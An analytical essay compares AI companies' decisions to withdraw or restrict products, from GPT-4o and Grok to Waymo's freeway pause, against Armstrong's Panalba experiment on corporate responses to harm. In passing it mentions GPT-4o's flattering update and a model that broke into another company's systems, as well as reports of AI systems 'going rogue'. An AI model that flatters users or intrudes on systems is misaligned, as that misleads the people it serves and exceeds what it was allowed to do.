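On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused its freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. These details come from *Fortune*'s November article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of them, according to *Carscoops*.

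Waymo therefore paused freeway rides voluntarily everywhere except California, where the state had ordered the pause. Waymo's pause is also the one case in which stopping may have done harm. According to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that also holds on freeways, which is uncertain, passengers who switched to ordinary taxis during the pause were in more danger than they would have been in a Waymo.

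### The cases on Panalba's scale

Armstrong's boards could recall the drug, stop production and sell the remaining stock, stop promoting it, keep selling it until the ban, or keep selling it and fight the ban. For software, "withdraw" means removing a model or feature, or cancelling it before launch. "Stop new supply" means existing users keep it but nobody new can have it. "Stop promoting" covers products supplied only to people who ask for them or whom the company has vetted.

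| Case | Evidence in the company's hands | First response | Later position | Main prompt for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery update | Testers' doubts, April 2025 | Continue | Withdraw, within days | Public complaints |
| GPT-4o and distressed users | Study of heavy users, March 2025 | Continue | Stop promoting, August 2025; withdraw, February 2026 | Newer models; lawsuits may have helped |
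| Character.AI and minors | Lawsuit, October 2024 | Continue | Withdraw from minors, November 2025 | Lawsuits, press, regulators |
| Meta's chatbots and minors | Staff objections, early 2024 | Continue | Withdraw AI characters from teenagers, January 2026 | Reuters' report and the states |
| Grok's images of real people | Press reports, May 2025 | Continue | Continue until ordered to stop | Regulators in several countries |
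| ChatGPT's adult mode | Advisers' warnings, by early 2026 | Postpone the launch | Withdraw, March 2026 | Staff, investors, press |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Own tests, by April 2026 | Stop promoting | Unchanged for later Mythos models | Own tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Own tests, August 2026 | Stop promoting its most dangerous abilities | Unchanged at launch | Own tests, after a break-in by another model |
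| GPT-6.1 Astra | Own tests, September 2026 | Withdraw | A later version on sale by November | Own tests |
| Waymo on freeways | Incidents before 11 November 2026 | Continue until ordered to stop | Withdraw from all freeways | California's ban |

Some of the placements are arguable. Grok could go under "withdraw", since X announced a general block on editing photos of real people. But X promised to block generated images only where the law forbade them, and later reports suggest that the blocks didn't always work.

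No company stopped supplying new users while continuing to serve existing ones, because copying a model costs almost nothing and there is no stock to sell off. In all six cases where the product was already on sale, the company at first kept selling it. All four decisions made before a launch ended in some restraint. The difference may be real, since holding back a product costs less when it has no customers yet, but it also comes partly from how the cases are sorted. If a company ignores a warning and launches anyway, as OpenAI did with its flattering update, the case is counted among products already on sale.

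No company in the table fought an order as Upjohn did, but governments have issued hardly any, so Armstrong's figure of 79% is untested for AI companies. His finding that none of 57 control groups chose a recall can't be compared with the table either, because his boards decided once, in 45 minutes, while these companies had months in which reporters, lawyers and regulators could change their minds.

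Lobbying against AI laws is a looser parallel to fighting the ban. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour light regulation, and Meta set up funds of its own. That autumn technology trade groups opposed a California bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors. The governor vetoed it and signed a milder one.

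These lobbying campaigns resemble Upjohn's because they delay the day when someone can force a company to stop. But Upjohn was defending one drug with reported deaths against one order, while a lobbyist opposes a general rule that may be badly drafted and covers products that have hurt nobody. A company that lobbies can also still withdraw a harmful model. The companies don't all lobby for the same thing, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

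The table omits open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The company that hosted a popular version deleted it the following year, but people had already downloaded it millions of times, and those copies still work. The only decision a company makes about such a model is whether to release it, because if it learns of harm afterwards it can do little more than apologise and stop offering the file.

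### Ambiguous warnings

Evidence on how people interpret doubt led to the prediction that frontier AI companies will read ambiguous warnings in favour of release. OpenAI's responses to testers' unease about the GPT-4o update and to the study of heavy users both fit this prediction. OpenAI also had less evidence to judge by, because days before the update it had revised its safety framework to stop treating persuasion as a danger to test for before release. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that downgrading deception "strikes me as a mistake". Another researcher thought the change reasonable because manipulation is hard to measure before a launch.

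The Astra case goes against the prediction, because OpenAI had an ambiguous result about cyberattacks and treated the model as dangerous, as its own rule required. The adult mode decision also goes against it, though OpenAI acted more slowly and no rule required it to. The Meta and Grok cases are weak evidence either way because the harms weren't ambiguous. Meta's written rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children, and Grok undressed people in large numbers of photographs.

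The cases seem to differ in whether the company had decided beforehand what to do when in doubt. This fits the prediction's reasoning but narrows it to the claim that companies favour release when no test or rule covers the harm. Benefits to users are a competing explanation. Many people liked GPT-4o, and some said it had helped them through bad periods, a benefit Panalba did not offer. A director who kept GPT-4o on sale may have honestly weighed the benefit to those people against the harm to others.

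### A public benefit purpose

The second prediction was that a public benefit purpose will have little effect on release decisions unless pay, hiring or enforcement also change. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in late October 2025. Before then, it launched the flattering update, brought GPT-4o back for subscribers and announced the adult mode. Since then, it has retired GPT-4o, shelved the adult mode, slowed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

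That appears to be a large change that goes against the prediction. But the reorganisation also brought an agreement that Delaware's attorney general can enforce, which is one of the prediction's conditions. Over the same months, OpenAI's models became far more dangerous, the lawsuits multiplied, and one of its models broke into another company's systems. Any of these could explain the change better than the wording of the charter, since OpenAI had put its mission ahead of profit on paper all along.

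Comparing companies is no more helpful. Anthropic has a public purpose and shows restraint, while Meta never had one and xAI gave its up before the first reports about Grok, but the founders' caution may explain both the charters and the behavior. The cases are consistent with the prediction but are a weak test of it.

### Publicity, lawsuits, customers and fines

Companies acted fastest in response to publicity. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within four days of starting to roll it out. Meta deleted its passages after Reuters sent questions and before the story ran. X restricted Grok within about two weeks of when the flood of images began, although reports of the same fault had been public since May, when far fewer people were paying attention. Companies responded more slowly to lawsuits. Character.AI took 13 months to keep minors out of open-ended chats, and OpenAI kept GPT-4o for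 more than five months after the Raine family sued. Similarly, news about safety prompted carmakers to issue recalls, but news about liability had no detectable effect.

Customers sometimes pushed companies to keep models with known harms. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025 after customers objected to losing it. By February 2026, so few of them still used it that OpenAI could retire it. One would expect this timing from a company that considers how much revenue it would lose by withdrawing a model.

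The prediction compared publicity with fines, but no company in the ten cases faced only a statutory fine, so they can't test that comparison. X made its largest concession two days after Ofcom opened an investigation that could cost it a tenth of its revenue, but newspapers were covering little else about the company at the time, and the case can't separate the two pressures. The choice of cases also favours the prediction, because outsiders mostly learn about harms through publicity, so the known cases will nearly always involve it.

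Companies can also act faster when the product is software. X could even switch off a feature in one country and leave it on in another. Responding in four days is therefore less impressive for a chatbot than for a drug, and taking 13 months is worse.

### Holding back alone

The market experiments predict that a frontier AI company will hold back alone only where its peers and customers would condemn the release. OpenAI's adult mode fits this well. xAI was already selling flirtatious companions, so OpenAI could have argued that adults would go elsewhere, but it shelved the feature after its advisers, staff and investors objected. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview fits too, since few security experts would have forgiven the company for giving attackers a way into every major browser. OpenAI restricted Astra in much the same way five months later, which suggests that such restrictions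 were becoming a norm between the two companies. OpenAI has not publicly used its competitor clause in any of these cases.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is difficult to reconcile with the prediction. Rivals were selling capable agents with faults of their own, and customers would probably have welcomed a better one. If OpenAI had said nothing, hardly anyone would have known that there was a release to condemn. Zeff points out that the decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue, so OpenAI may have feared the reaction to the next incident more than the reaction to the launch. That would fit the prediction, but almost any restraint can be explained by fear of some future scandal. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI gave up little by holding back. It had a recent model on sale and another on the way, and it lost a few weeks' lead at most.

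The word "only" in the prediction is probably too strong, because a company also holds back alone when the product would compete mainly with its other products.

### Who raised the alarm

The last prediction was that a safety body changes release decisions only if it receives warnings directly, can block a release, and can't be dismissed by the people it checks. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra contradicts this. The concerns came from OpenAI researchers, who work for the leaders who make the final decision. The researchers had direct information, but they couldn't block the launch and had no protection from dismissal.

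The researchers had measurements, so Jain could say that the model did worse than its predecessor on specific tests, whereas the people who doubted GPT-4o in 2025 could only say that it felt slightly off. Insiders without independence can apparently get their way when they have measurements and the company gives up little by agreeing. Both conditions may be missing in the case that matters most, when a company has no other model to sell and a rival is about to launch.

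OpenAI's well-being advisers also had none of the three powers. They objected to the adult mode, but OpenAI kept planning it until newspapers and investors learned of their objections. So advisers can influence a company's decisions if their advice leaks, although the company can respond to leaks by asking for less advice.

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee are not known to have taken part in any of the ten decisions. They may have done nothing or worked in private. The outside assessors arrived in the autumn, too late for most of the cases. Only California's regulators met all three conditions. The highway patrol saw the cars for itself, the state could order them off the freeways, and Waymo couldn't dismiss the patrol or the state. Waymo stopped in California and in the other states.
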